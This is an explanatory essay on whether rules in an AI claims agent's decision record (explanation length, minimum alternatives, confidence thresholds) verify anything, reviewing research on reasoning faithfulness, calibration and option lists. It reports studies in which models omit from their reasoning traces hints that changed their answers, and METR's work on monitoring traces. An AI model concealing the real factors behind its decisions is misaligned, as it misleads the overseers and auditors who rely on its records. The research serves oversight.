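Tests that don't involve reading the text can also mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes measures that hide parts of the text from the model and record how much its answer probabilities change. For a model trained to repair faulty code, one of these measures depended strongly on the model's uncertainty about its answer, so a high score could reflect that uncertainty even if the model used no hidden shortcut.

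Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the concepts active inside five fairly small models when they answered directly and when they answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared concepts to see whether the answer became less likely. The two sets overlapped a good deal, but high overlap raised the chance of a strong effect on the answer by only 8%. Some concepts that drove the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. The test is useful because it doesn't rely on a judge's reading of the text, but an insurer that rents a model through an API can't run it.

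### Omission or misreporting?

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test. A written explanation has to compress a computation spread across a whole network, so it always leaves things out. In their view, a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

In a replication on three small and medium-sized models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the relevant traces unfaithful. Another test, run on the same traces, replaces the entire trace with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the trace was contributing something. The answer changed in up to 60% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint, though much less often in other settings. A third test, also run on these traces, trains the model to forget a single reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that the test could handle contained a step that mattered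 to the answer.

They also found that a hint can influence the trace without appearing in it. The stray note about an earlier approval might lead the claims agent to read the plumber's report charitably. Its trace would then read, "The report describes a burst, bursts are covered, so pay." The agent did pay for that reason, but the trace omits the note that made the charitable reading attractive. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that sentences in a trace generally help the model reach an answer, and that the model leaves out the hint because mentioning it may not help.

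This is a good argument against calling such traces fabricated, but an auditor still needs to know the missing factor.

Their experiment with repeated sampling illustrates the difference. Zaman and Srivastava had the models write many traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one out of k would mention the hint. For gemma-3-4b with a professor's hint, this chance came close to 0.9 when k was 16. They take the rise as a sign that the model was able to disclose the hint and had merely left it out of some traces. But if every trace had the same independent chance p of mentioning the hint, then

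1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9

gives p ≈ 0.13. A model that discloses the hint about one time in eight would be enough to produce that result. The insurer gets one record per claim, not sixteen. And for hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra samples made little difference, so omission through brevity can't be the whole story.

The most lenient of Young's three classifiers found no acknowledgement of the hint in 17% of the switches, and the strictest found none in 30%. Neither figure can be quoted as the rate at which agents misreport their reasons, because the hints were artificial and only cases where the hint worked were included. But even the lower figure means that the insurer can't treat a plausible explanation from a capable model as proof that the stated reason produced the decision.

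### METR's reply: unfaithful traces can still be informative

A model's reasoning trace can be useful evidence of how it reached a decision even when it is not a faithful account. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued this in August 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR treated the trace as a scratchpad and reasoned that if a model needs to write something down in order to use it, that information will probably appear in the trace.

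To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths questions they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to decode, such as an expression that required the model to count the characters in a sentence, including spaces, and add 4,002. The answers were whole numbers and the questions were not multiple choice, so the models could not realistically guess them.

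In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. When METR applied a stricter standard, which required the model to say that it was using the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

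METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the question, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it guess whether there had been one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well on simple clues, which the models often failed to mention.

These figures are impressive, but they come from a favourable setting. METR used what it calls a "rather unnatural prompt" to make the models use the clues, and this may also have made them talk about the clues more. False alarms would also matter in practice. Suppose the agent based its decisions on something it shouldn't have used in 100 of the insurer's 10,000 claims. A detector with the same accuracy would flag 99 of those and 376 of the others, so only about one flag in five would be correct. A claims department could still manage this, since it would have to review only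 475 files instead of 10,000.

METR's argument mostly counts against a length rule for the explanation field. The detector had a full trace in which the model had worked out its answer, but an agent doesn't need the explanation in a decision record to reach its decision. Many claims decisions also resemble the simple clues. An agent can probably compare the date a policy lapsed with the date of the loss without writing anything down, so neither its trace nor its explanation has to contain the comparison. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* supports this distinction between simple and complex tasks with newer models, which followed simple hints without disclosing them but largely stopped doing so when the hints were complex.

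### Does writing more improve the decision?

A minimum length could be worth having even if explanations were unreliable, provided that writing them made agents decide better. The way language models compute gives good reason to think that writing can help. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, explains that a model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there, using the text as external memory.

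This should matter in settlement calculations. If a kitchen repair cost $4,200, the policy caps plumbing work at $4,000 and the customer bears the first $500, the agent must apply the cap and then subtract $500. An agent that first writes "capped at 4,000" is less likely to miss the cap and pay $3,700 instead of $3,500. The settlement amounts in the *InsClaimBench* results leave room for improvement.

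The evidence is positive for problems of this type and weak for many others. According to Pan and colleagues, Sprague and colleagues (2025) combined results from 20 benchmarks and found large gains from step-by-step reasoning mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. Gains elsewhere were far smaller or negative, and reasoning often made a negligible difference on questions that mostly require knowledge or common sense. Other researchers studied BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because models had done badly on them, and found that many tasks, the ones that needed several steps, became solvable once models wrote out their steps.

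Written reasoning can also do harm. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that it substantially lowered models' accuracy on psychology tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate, such as certain riddles and intuitive judgments. Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that reasoning helped with block-stacking puzzles only when the examples in the prompt closely matched the problem. The benefit faded quickly as the puzzles became harder than the examples.

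Claims handling involves both arithmetic, such as calculating the settlement amount, and judgment, such as deciding from a plumber's description whether a leak was "sudden". The agent that wrongly paid for the seeping joint had missed a sentence on the second page of the report. Having to write more might have led it to reread the report, but it might equally have led it to write a fuller argument based on the first page.

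#### How much is enough?

Wu and colleagues, whose work Young summarises in *Lie to Me*, found that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. If a claims agent followed the same pattern, an insurer using length as a warning sign would need a maximum as well as a minimum. The best length would presumably differ between a lapsed policy and a disputed cause of damage, so the same limits would suit few claims.

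Work from 2026 suggests why extra text may stop helping. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues used probes to read a model's internal state while it reasoned, and found that models often reach an answer early and then keep writing. Ye and colleagues found that text has less and less influence on the answer after a point 70% to 85% of the way through a reasoning chain. A rule that makes an agent write more could easily produce more of this late text.

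The content of the reasoning does not always matter in the expected way either. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers even though the worked examples in their prompts contained invalid reasoning, as long as the examples were relevant and coherent. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared what each step of a reasoning trace appears to rely on with what the model actually relied on when it wrote that step. Across mathematical and multi-step reasoning tasks, unfaithful reasoning was consistently associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct.

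So even a perfect test of faithfulness would not test whether a decision is correct. An agent may faithfully report a bad reason, and it may reach the right payment by a method that is not in its explanation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its sum.

### A text field filled in afterwards

Nearly all of this evidence on accuracy concerns text that a model writes before it answers, so it doesn't necessarily apply to the explanation field of a decision record. If the agent has already chosen "pay", an explanation written afterwards cannot change that choice, however long it is.

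A later explanation could still have an effect. The agent may be able to read it in the next step, so an explanation of the coverage decision could influence how the agent calculates the amount. That might help, or it might commit the agent to an early mistake. An agent that knows from its prompt that it will have to explain itself might also reason more carefully beforehand. This is plausible, but the experiments on hints and reasoning length don't test it.

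Blocking a short explanation could also improve the decision, depending on what the developer's program does next. If the program only asks for a longer explanation, the agent can pad the text without changing its decision. If the program discards the decision and has the agent examine the claim again, the agent writes the new text before making a new choice, which could improve that choice. The benefit would then come from the second look. The revision wrapper in *Think Before You Act* had a similar effect on telecom tasks, but doubtful steps triggered it, not short explanations. A character count would trigger a second look at the correct denial of the lapsed policy but not at the claim about the seeping joint.

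Moving the explanation ahead of the choice is the easiest improvement, since it only requires reordering the fields. But 50 characters is still very little text. At roughly four characters per token, it is about 12 tokens, while the shortest median trace in *Lie to Me* was 827 tokens. Twelve tokens are enough to write down two dates and compare them, which is all the lapsed policy needed, but not to weigh the plumber's report against an exclusion clause. If the agent runs on a reasoning model, it has already written a trace before it reaches the record, so a dozen more tokens would probably add little.

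An insurer could test how explanations and their minimum length affect its own agent's decisions. It would take a few hundred closed claims whose correct outcomes it knows and run the agent on them with no explanation, with an explanation after the choice, and with an explanation before it. It would then repeat the two runs that include explanations, with minimums of 50 and 500 characters. If the share of correct payments barely changes between 50 and 500, the minimum is a formatting rule, and the insurer can set it at whatever length its claims handlers find easiest to read.

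## What does a minimum number of alternatives verify?

Checking for a minimum number of alternatives verifies that the decision record lists at least that many options. Waxell says its rule requires the agent to have evaluated multiple options, but counting the options listed can't establish that the agent evaluated them.

A list can reach the minimum and still be worthless. The entries may be one option in two wordings, as in the record for the seeping joint. An option may be infeasible, such as sending an inspector to a kitchen that the customer has already rebuilt. The agent may have written "deny" without reading the exclusions that would justify a denial. Or "deny" may appear on every list even though the insurer doesn't let the agent deny claims.

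The claims agent always has the same three options, so a developer could hard-code the list, just like the explanation and the confidence score. The list would then be the same for the lapsed policy and the seeping joint, and would contain no information about either claim.

### When another option helps

More options can plainly be useful when the agent has to go and find them. Suppose the insurer's agent also chooses the firm that repairs the kitchen, and each firm's offer has a value between 0 (useless) and 1 (ideal). If the values are independent and every value in that range is equally likely, the best of n offers is below x only when all n are, which has probability xⁿ. The expected value of the best offer is therefore

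E(best of n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n ÷ (n + 1)

or 0.50 for one offer, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. The second offer adds about 0.17, the third 0.08 and the fourth 0.05. If finding and examining an offer costs the equivalent of 0.10, the agent should get a second one and stop there.

This assumes that the offers are real and that the agent ranks them correctly. The table shows what happens when either assumption fails. A filler here is an entry with a value of 0, such as a firm that closed last year.

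| Entries on the list | All real, agent picks the best | All real, agent picks at random | One real and the rest fillers, agent picks the best | One real and the rest fillers, agent picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

An agent that can't rank the offers gains nothing from a longer list, and filler offers make its choice worse. Most real agents presumably fall between perfect ranking and guessing. A longer list also helps less when the offers are similar, because two firms that would send the same plumber are one option. The number of offers is the same in every column of the table, so an insurer that checks only that number can't tell which column its agent is in.

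### Managers with more than one option

The best-known evidence on real decisions comes from the management researcher Paul Nutt. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) analysed 356 decisions by senior managers in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada. Nutt interviewed the people involved, followed each decision for two years, and counted it as a success mainly if the organisation adopted it and kept using it. Managers developed multiple options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the others.

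*Rethinking out of the box*, from the Swiss business school IMD, reports a larger difference, with over half of single-option decisions failing compared with less than a third of the others. The 1999 percentages imply failure rates of 44% and 30% respectively.

A gap of 14 points is large, but this was not an experiment, and managers who developed several options may also have had more time or an easier problem. Ohio State University's *Effective decision making tactics*, which describes a slightly larger set of Nutt's cases, explains that a top official at each organisation suggested the decision and named two executives to interview. An organisation can also go on using a bad computer system for two years, so continued use does not show that a decision was good.

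Managers who started by setting an objective had a sustained-use rate of 70%, compared with 56% for those who started from a ready-made idea. The rates for multiple and single options were also 70% and 56%. Nutt found that managers with an objective searched more widely, so some of the apparent benefit of extra options could come from having a clear aim.

In one of his cases, staff at the Ohio Department of Claims saw a growing backlog of social security appeals and decided to handle them faster by grouping similar claims. The backlog kept growing until a claim took a year to process. The cause was a loophole in the legislation that had loosened the eligibility rules. The staff could have met a minimum of five alternatives by listing five ways to group claims, without getting any closer to the cause.

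Searches in the study succeeded most often when managers used what they learned in one round to write vendors a better request for the next. None of these searches failed, though there were only nine. Managers who asked for proposals only once kept the result in use for two years in 63% of cases. A count of options at the end wouldn't distinguish managers who learned between rounds from those who collected the same number of proposals in one round.

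People also may not examine every alternative on a list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) summarise earlier experiments in which decision makers with more than a few alternatives tended to consider only a narrow subset. An insurer that raised its minimum from two alternatives to six might get four more entries without any additional evaluation.

### Arguing against the favourite

For the claims agent, whose options are fixed, the more relevant question is whether a decision improves when someone seriously considers that the favoured answer is wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases in social judgment come from failing to consider the opposite possibility. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants in all, on how people take in new evidence about social issues they already have views on and how they test a first impression of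 someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did.

The exercise also works against anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to the first number they hear. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts an anchor value in a realistic setting and found that listing arguments against it reduced its effect. A second study found that the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite were additive, so arguing against an anchor reduces its effect without necessarily eliminating it.

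People in these experiments had to produce reasons against a particular belief. The insurer could similarly ask the agent, before it decides to pay, what in the file suggests that the damage was gradual. The agent would need the second page of the plumber's report to answer, but it can list "deny" as an alternative without using anything in the file.

A more elaborate procedure, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), has done less well. Intelligence agencies teach it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and looking only for evidence that supports it. The analyst lists several explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each item fits each explanation. ACH is therefore a strong test of whether requiring people to write down alternatives is enough to improve their judgment.

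*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort on a probability task. One group had recently trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it on the task, while the other was untrained. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more, and marginally less accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) studied how the fifty randomly assigned analysts had used their information. Those using ACH were less likely to take account of base rates, which are how common each explanation is before any evidence comes in.

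A further test, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, also did not support the claim that ACH improves probability judgments. People in the ACH group weighted evidence "pseudo-diagnostically", meaning they gave weight to evidence that fitted one explanation without properly considering how well it fitted the others.

The kitchen leak shows why this matters. By Bayes' rule, an item of evidence should multiply the odds of a burst against a gradual leak by the ratio

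P(evidence | burst) ÷ P(evidence | gradual leak)

An invoice for a new joint is about as likely after a slow leak as after a burst, so the ratio is near 1 and the invoice should hardly change the agent's view. A plumber's note that the joint had been seeping for months is much less likely after a burst, so the ratio is very small. An agent could list both causes, observe that the invoice is consistent with a burst, and pay. Its record would contain two real, distinct and feasible explanations, but its reasoning would still be bad because the invoice is about as consistent with a slow leak.

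These experiments are evidence against assuming that a longer list of hypotheses leads to a better judgment. They tested small groups of people on artificial tasks, however, so they don't prove that listing hypotheses is useless.

### Options written for a judge

Experience with the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 gives some idea of how organisations respond to a duty to discuss alternatives. Under the Act, a federal agency that plans a project with significant environmental effects must write an environmental impact statement that compares the proposal with alternatives. The agency doesn't have to choose the least harmful option.

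For *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act Processes Across Federal Land Management Agencies*, Stern and Mortimer (2009) interviewed 25 people involved in such reviews at four agencies. In some cases, the team analysed an alternative that everyone was certain the agency would not select. One interviewee expected a lawsuit and wanted a complete analysis of an option outside the usual range to show the judge. In other cases, staff created alternatives specifically to make the agency's preferred one look more acceptable.

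Other interviewees had worked hard to avoid such token options, and one described an unwanted option that turned out to be good. Members of the public had asked an agency to restore a forest by thinning it without selling any timber. The staff thought the idea was ridiculous, but they analysed it anyway and found it feasible and reasonably effective. This case supports requiring alternatives, because the interviewee said the team would otherwise have discarded the idea at the start. However, the option came from outside the team, and the staff learned its value by analysing it.

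Stern and Mortimer don't claim that their interviewees were representative, so their study can't show how common token options are. Steinemann (2001), in *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment*, also found that alternatives often reflected an agency's own agenda and its liking for the proposed action. She attributes much of this to the assessment typically starting after the agency has proposed a project and become attached to it. A decision record that an agent fills in after choosing has the same problem. Token options are familiar enough that the International Association for Impact Assessment, in *Alternatives in Project EIA*, tells its members not to include "false" alternatives just to justify the preferred one.

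#### How courts judge the options

Courts judge the alternatives in an impact statement by whether the agency considered a reasonable range given the project's purpose, not simply by how many it listed. The 1981 federal guidance known as *Forty Questions* told agencies to rigorously explore all reasonable alternatives, briefly explain why they had eliminated others, and make sure that the decision maker considered the options in the statement. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025) notes that the alternatives must also be technically and economically feasible.

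An agency need not evaluate an option that fails to serve its stated purpose, so how it describes that purpose can exclude alternatives. An agency that defines its need as "a four-lane road through the valley" has already excluded a railway. Steinhoff argues in *Federal Environmental Impact Statements* that overstating needs in this way leads to needless environmental harm. A developer can similarly narrow an agent's options through the prompt. If the agent is told to "settle this claim today", referring the claim to a human is hardly a serious option.

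Agencies usually win these disputes. *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law* (2006) examined 37 challenges in the federal appeals courts from 1996 to 2005 and found that agencies won 30. The most common complaint was that the agency had not considered the full range of reasonable alternatives, and the second most common was that it had framed its purpose and need improperly.

The standard has since become more lenient. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway line in Utah, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how deeply they examine feasible alternatives. It said courts should not micromanage such choices "so long as they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in the National Law Review). Outside environmental law, too, federal agencies have to respond only to "significant and viable" alternatives,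 according to *Responding to Alternatives*, which calls the courts' method of identifying them largely ad hoc.

Even this deferential review tests more than a minimum count does, because a judge can reject an infeasible option or ask why the agency dismissed a good one. Two entries would satisfy the count even if no court would regard them as alternatives.

### Language models and lists of options

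Asking a language model for a list tends to produce more varied answers. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared three ways of generating several answers with the same computing budget: answering the prompt several times independently, writing all the answers in one pass, and writing them one after another with access to the earlier ones. The two methods that gave the model access to its other answers produced more diversity at comparable quality. So if an agent has to invent its options, it is reasonable to ask for three.

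Without such a request, a model may keep returning one answer even when others are equally valid. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles for which the researchers knew every solution. Presenting the puzzle in a random order increased the variety of answers more than telling the model to choose at random or modestly raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The three main models also followed a search order when the prompt specified one.

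So the option an agent prefers may depend partly on the order in which it sees the options. The experiments also showed that models could reach alternatives they rarely gave, but only when the prompt included extra information. *Many Solutions, One Answer* points out that this doesn't show the model weighed those alternatives when it answered the original question. Similarly, an agent that can write "deny" in a decision record hasn't necessarily considered denying.

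#### Staying with the first answer

Models that keep writing after they reach an answer seldom improve it much. *First Try Matters* (2025) located the first candidate answer in each reasoning trace and compared it with the final one. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas an insurer would want more reflection on the hard ones.

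*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a type of reflection that only affirms the previous step, often after the model has already given the correct answer. This resembles anchoring, but models keep many first answers because they are right. The small gain shows that late reconsideration adds little on these mostly mathematical problems, but it doesn't show that models ignore good alternatives.

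*Illusions of reflection* (2025) is more worrying because its models had already failed and had been told to try again. The open-ended task was to write questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Reflection raised every model's pass rate, but across 567 attempts the models repeated the same category of error 85.36% of the time, and reasoning models did no better than the others. In one example, o4-mini chose an existing test question while fluently mentioning the task's rule against copying.

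The study also compared different prompts asking the models to reflect. A plain request to retry did about as well, statistically, as two of the structured prompts. An insurer that sends a claim back to an AI agent with "list another option" might therefore get much the same benefit from "try again", and the agent could repeat its original mistake in either case.

#### Choosing from the list

A model can do well when someone else has put the right answer on the list. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a model either wrote its own answer to each of 1,080 tasks or selected one of four candidates. It was right 94.72% of the time when writing and 97.59% when selecting. The researchers included the correct answer in every list and spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions. When an agent writes its own options, the correct one may not be among them.

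Longer lists also make selection harder. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) measured two models built to choose among written options, with lists of 2 to 35. The odds of a correct choice fell roughly as

odds(K options) = odds(2 options) × (K − 1)^(−b)

with b between 0.68 and 0.88. If such a model is right 90% of the time with two options, the formula gives 83% to 85% with three and 73% to 78% with five. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a guess is right half the time with two options and only a fifth of the time with five. The position of the correct option had a detectable effect in just one of six tests, so these models weren't generally biased towards the top of the list.

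Adding an option also changed how strongly the models favoured the correct answer over a given rival, even though neither answer had changed. An option's probability therefore has to be read with the rest of the list. If a claims agent behaves the same way, a filler option added to meet the minimum could alter the confidence score that the next check examines. However, *Rigel-Ladon* tested small models that choose in a single pass, not agents that read files and use tools.

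No published experiment seems to have imposed a minimum number of alternatives on an agent and measured whether its decisions improve. The closest experiments test models that generate several answers, reconsider one, or choose from a supplied list. Their results give some reason to request several options when the agent has to find them, as with the repair firms, but little reason to expect a benefit when the options are always pay, deny and refer.

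The insurer can use its existing records to count how often the agent chooses each option over a thousand claims. If "deny" is on every list and the agent never chooses it, either the agent can't deny claims or something is wrong with how it evaluates them. The insurer can also compare the reasons the agent gives for not denying each claim. If they are word for word the same for a burst pipe and a leaking roof, the agent probably didn't derive them from the files.

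Requiring the agent to record the strongest evidence against the option it favours before it chooses, with the page of the claim file the evidence comes from, would be more useful than requiring a second option. Lord and colleagues gave people a similar instruction, but its effect on agents would need testing. The agent could still write "none", but in the case of the seeping joint, a claims handler could check the second page of the plumber's report and see that the entry was false.

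## What does a confidence threshold verify?

A confidence threshold verifies that the score in the decision record meets a set minimum. The score is the agent's own estimate of how likely its decision is to be right, so the threshold is only as reliable as that estimate.

The threshold still has a better rationale than the rules on explanations and alternatives, because an insurer that knew the probability of a mistake could work out whether the agent should act alone. The length of an explanation has no obvious connection with the cost of a mistake.

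### Act or escalate

Call the probability that the agent's decision is right p, the cost of an error L and the cost of a human review r. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average. Escalating costs r, if the reviewer always decides correctly. The agent should therefore act only when

(1 − p)L < r, which means p > 1 − r/L

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for an agent whose stated confidence equals its true probability of being right, and proves that expected loss rises as the gap between the two grows.

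Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $500 and a review costs $50, so the threshold is 1 − 50/500 = 0.90. If only 60% of the decisions the agent scores at 0.90 are right, acting on one of them costs 0.4 × $500 = $200 on average, four times the cost of a review. The wrapper still lets the decision through because its score meets the threshold.

The review cost is fairly easy to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The cost of an error varies much more from claim to claim, and the threshold varies with it:

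| Cost of an error | Threshold if a review costs $50 |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.50 |
| $167 | 0.70 |
| $500 | 0.90 |
| $4,200 | 0.99 |

Waxell's default of 0.7 is therefore right only when an error costs a little over three times as much as a review. If the error is wrongly paying the whole $4,200 for the seeping joint, the threshold should be about 0.99. Boss sets a separate threshold for each type of action, which is closer to the formula than a single minimum.

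Reviewers also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) deals with a junior agent that can pass its task to a senior one, and its threshold allows for this:

threshold = q − r/L + nk/L

Here q is the probability that the senior gets it right, n is the number of steps the junior has left, and k is the cost of each step. If q is 0.97, as for the human experts in *InsClaimBench*, the threshold at the last step is 0.87 for a $500 error and a $50 review. With ten steps left at $1 each, the threshold rises to 0.89, because escalating would save the cost of those steps. The formula compares escalating now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of continuing for a while and escalating later.

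The insurer also has to decide what the score measures. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the joint failed suddenly, and chooses "refer". It could state 0.5 as its confidence that the claim is covered, or 0.95 as its confidence that a human should decide. As documented, Waxell's check applies the same minimum to every option. Under "block", a score of 0.5 would stop the agent from referring the claim it was unsure about.

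### Two ways a score can be good

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its observed rate of success, so that about 90% of the decisions it states at 0.90 turn out to be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the decisions into bands by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of right decisions in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contain more decisions:

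ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share right in band b − average score in band b|

where n_b is the number of decisions in band b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect. If every decision has a score of 0.90 and 60% are right, the ECE is 0.30.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank right decisions above wrong ones, which is separate from calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 when scores are unrelated to success and 1 when every right decision scores above every wrong one. Some studies also use the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

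Three imaginary agents show why an insurer needs to know both. Each decides 100 claims and gets 80 right. An error again costs $500 and a review costs $50.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on right decisions | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Score on wrong decisions | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claims that pass a threshold of 0.90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
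| Total cost at that threshold | $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Agent A's confidence scores rank every correct decision above every wrong one, yet a threshold of 0.90 catches none of its errors. A threshold of 0.93 would send only the 20 wrong decisions to review and cut the cost to $1,000. Agent C's log looks almost the same, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct decisions. The same is true of Agent B, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Agent B's scores still lead to the right policy, which is to review everything from an agent that is right 80% of the time.

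### How accurate are agents' scores?

Several 2026 studies measured agents' stated confidence on many-step tasks, and nearly all found large overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that usually involve several files. A second agent, built on the same model, then examined each finished repair and estimated the probability that it worked.

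| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

For 72% of the failed repairs, the estimate was at least 0.7, high enough to pass Waxell's default minimum. These agents resemble Agent C more than Agent A, because their scores were too high and differed little between good and bad repairs. The exact gaps may not hold, since 100 tasks is a small sample and newer versions of all three models have since come out.

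Asking several models may not help much. Before any work began, the three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Kaddour and colleagues got better results by telling the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The share of failed repairs with an estimate of at least 0.7 fell to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair 0.85, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 0.25 because it noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field. The repair failed. This is some support for asking the claims agent for evidence against paying before it states a score. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of each assessment from $0.23 to $0.52, which is still far less than a $50 review.

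#### Unsure about what?

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found overconfidence on shopping, household and website tasks too. With GPT-5.1, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and stated confidence exceeded the success rate for every prompt on every set of tasks. Matsnev concludes that such scores can be useful for ranking but aren't probabilities until someone recalibrates them.

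A low score can also have two different causes. If a customer writes only "water damage in the kitchen" and gives no date, the agent should ask for the date. If the file is complete but the plumber's report is hard to interpret, the agent should refer the claim to a handler. A single score doesn't show which cause applies. Matsnev therefore had agents state their confidence in the action separately from their uncertainty about the request, and ask for clarification when that uncertainty reached 0.5.

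Half of the test tasks had details missing. F1 combines how many unclear requests an agent catches with how often its questions are warranted. On the household tasks, the separate score improved F1 by 73% over a single confidence score. It also helped on the shopping tasks, but GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of only 0.15 there.

No threshold suited every model. On the household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 from 0.71 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.74 to 0.07. An insurer that copied a threshold from another company's agent could see a similar gain or loss.

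Requiring more scores may also reduce task success. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the separate scores, which Matsnev attributes to the agent using its reasoning for the scores instead of the task. Each combination of model, prompt and task set covered only 100 tasks, so a difference of this size could be due to chance. The fall on the website tasks with GPT-5.1, from 32.1% to 19.2%, is less likely to be due to chance.

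#### Halfway through and at the end

An early warning that a task will fail would let the insurer stop it before paying for the rest. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence can provide one. Five models with published weights answered 646 difficult research questions, eight times each, by searching the web and reading pages. At every step, they stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

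At the midpoint, mean confidence was 77.05%, while the success rate was 30.77% and the ECE was 0.46. The scores were also poor at separating successes from failures. None of the measures tested, including several based on the model's token probabilities, had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end of the task, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to a good 0.85, but the ECE was still 0.34.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to "path switching", in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. This happened in 86.8% of runs on BrowseComp, the hardest of the three sets for the agents, and 8.5 times per run on average. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence started at 70%, fell to 55% as it changed its searches, and rose to 95% once it had found the right man. A wrapper that blocked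 steps with confidence under 70% would have stopped this successful run at the second step.

The same study reports what fixed thresholds would have caught if every score below the threshold counted as a prediction of failure:

| Point in the task | Threshold | Failures caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.8 | 62% | 68% |
| Midpoint | 0.9 | 96% | 64% |
| End | 0.8 | 46% | 95% |
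| End | 0.9 | 76% | 88% |

About 62% of all runs failed, so flags at the midpoint were hardly better than random flagging. Flags at the end were strong evidence of failure, but with a threshold of 0.8, more than half of the failed runs still passed the check.

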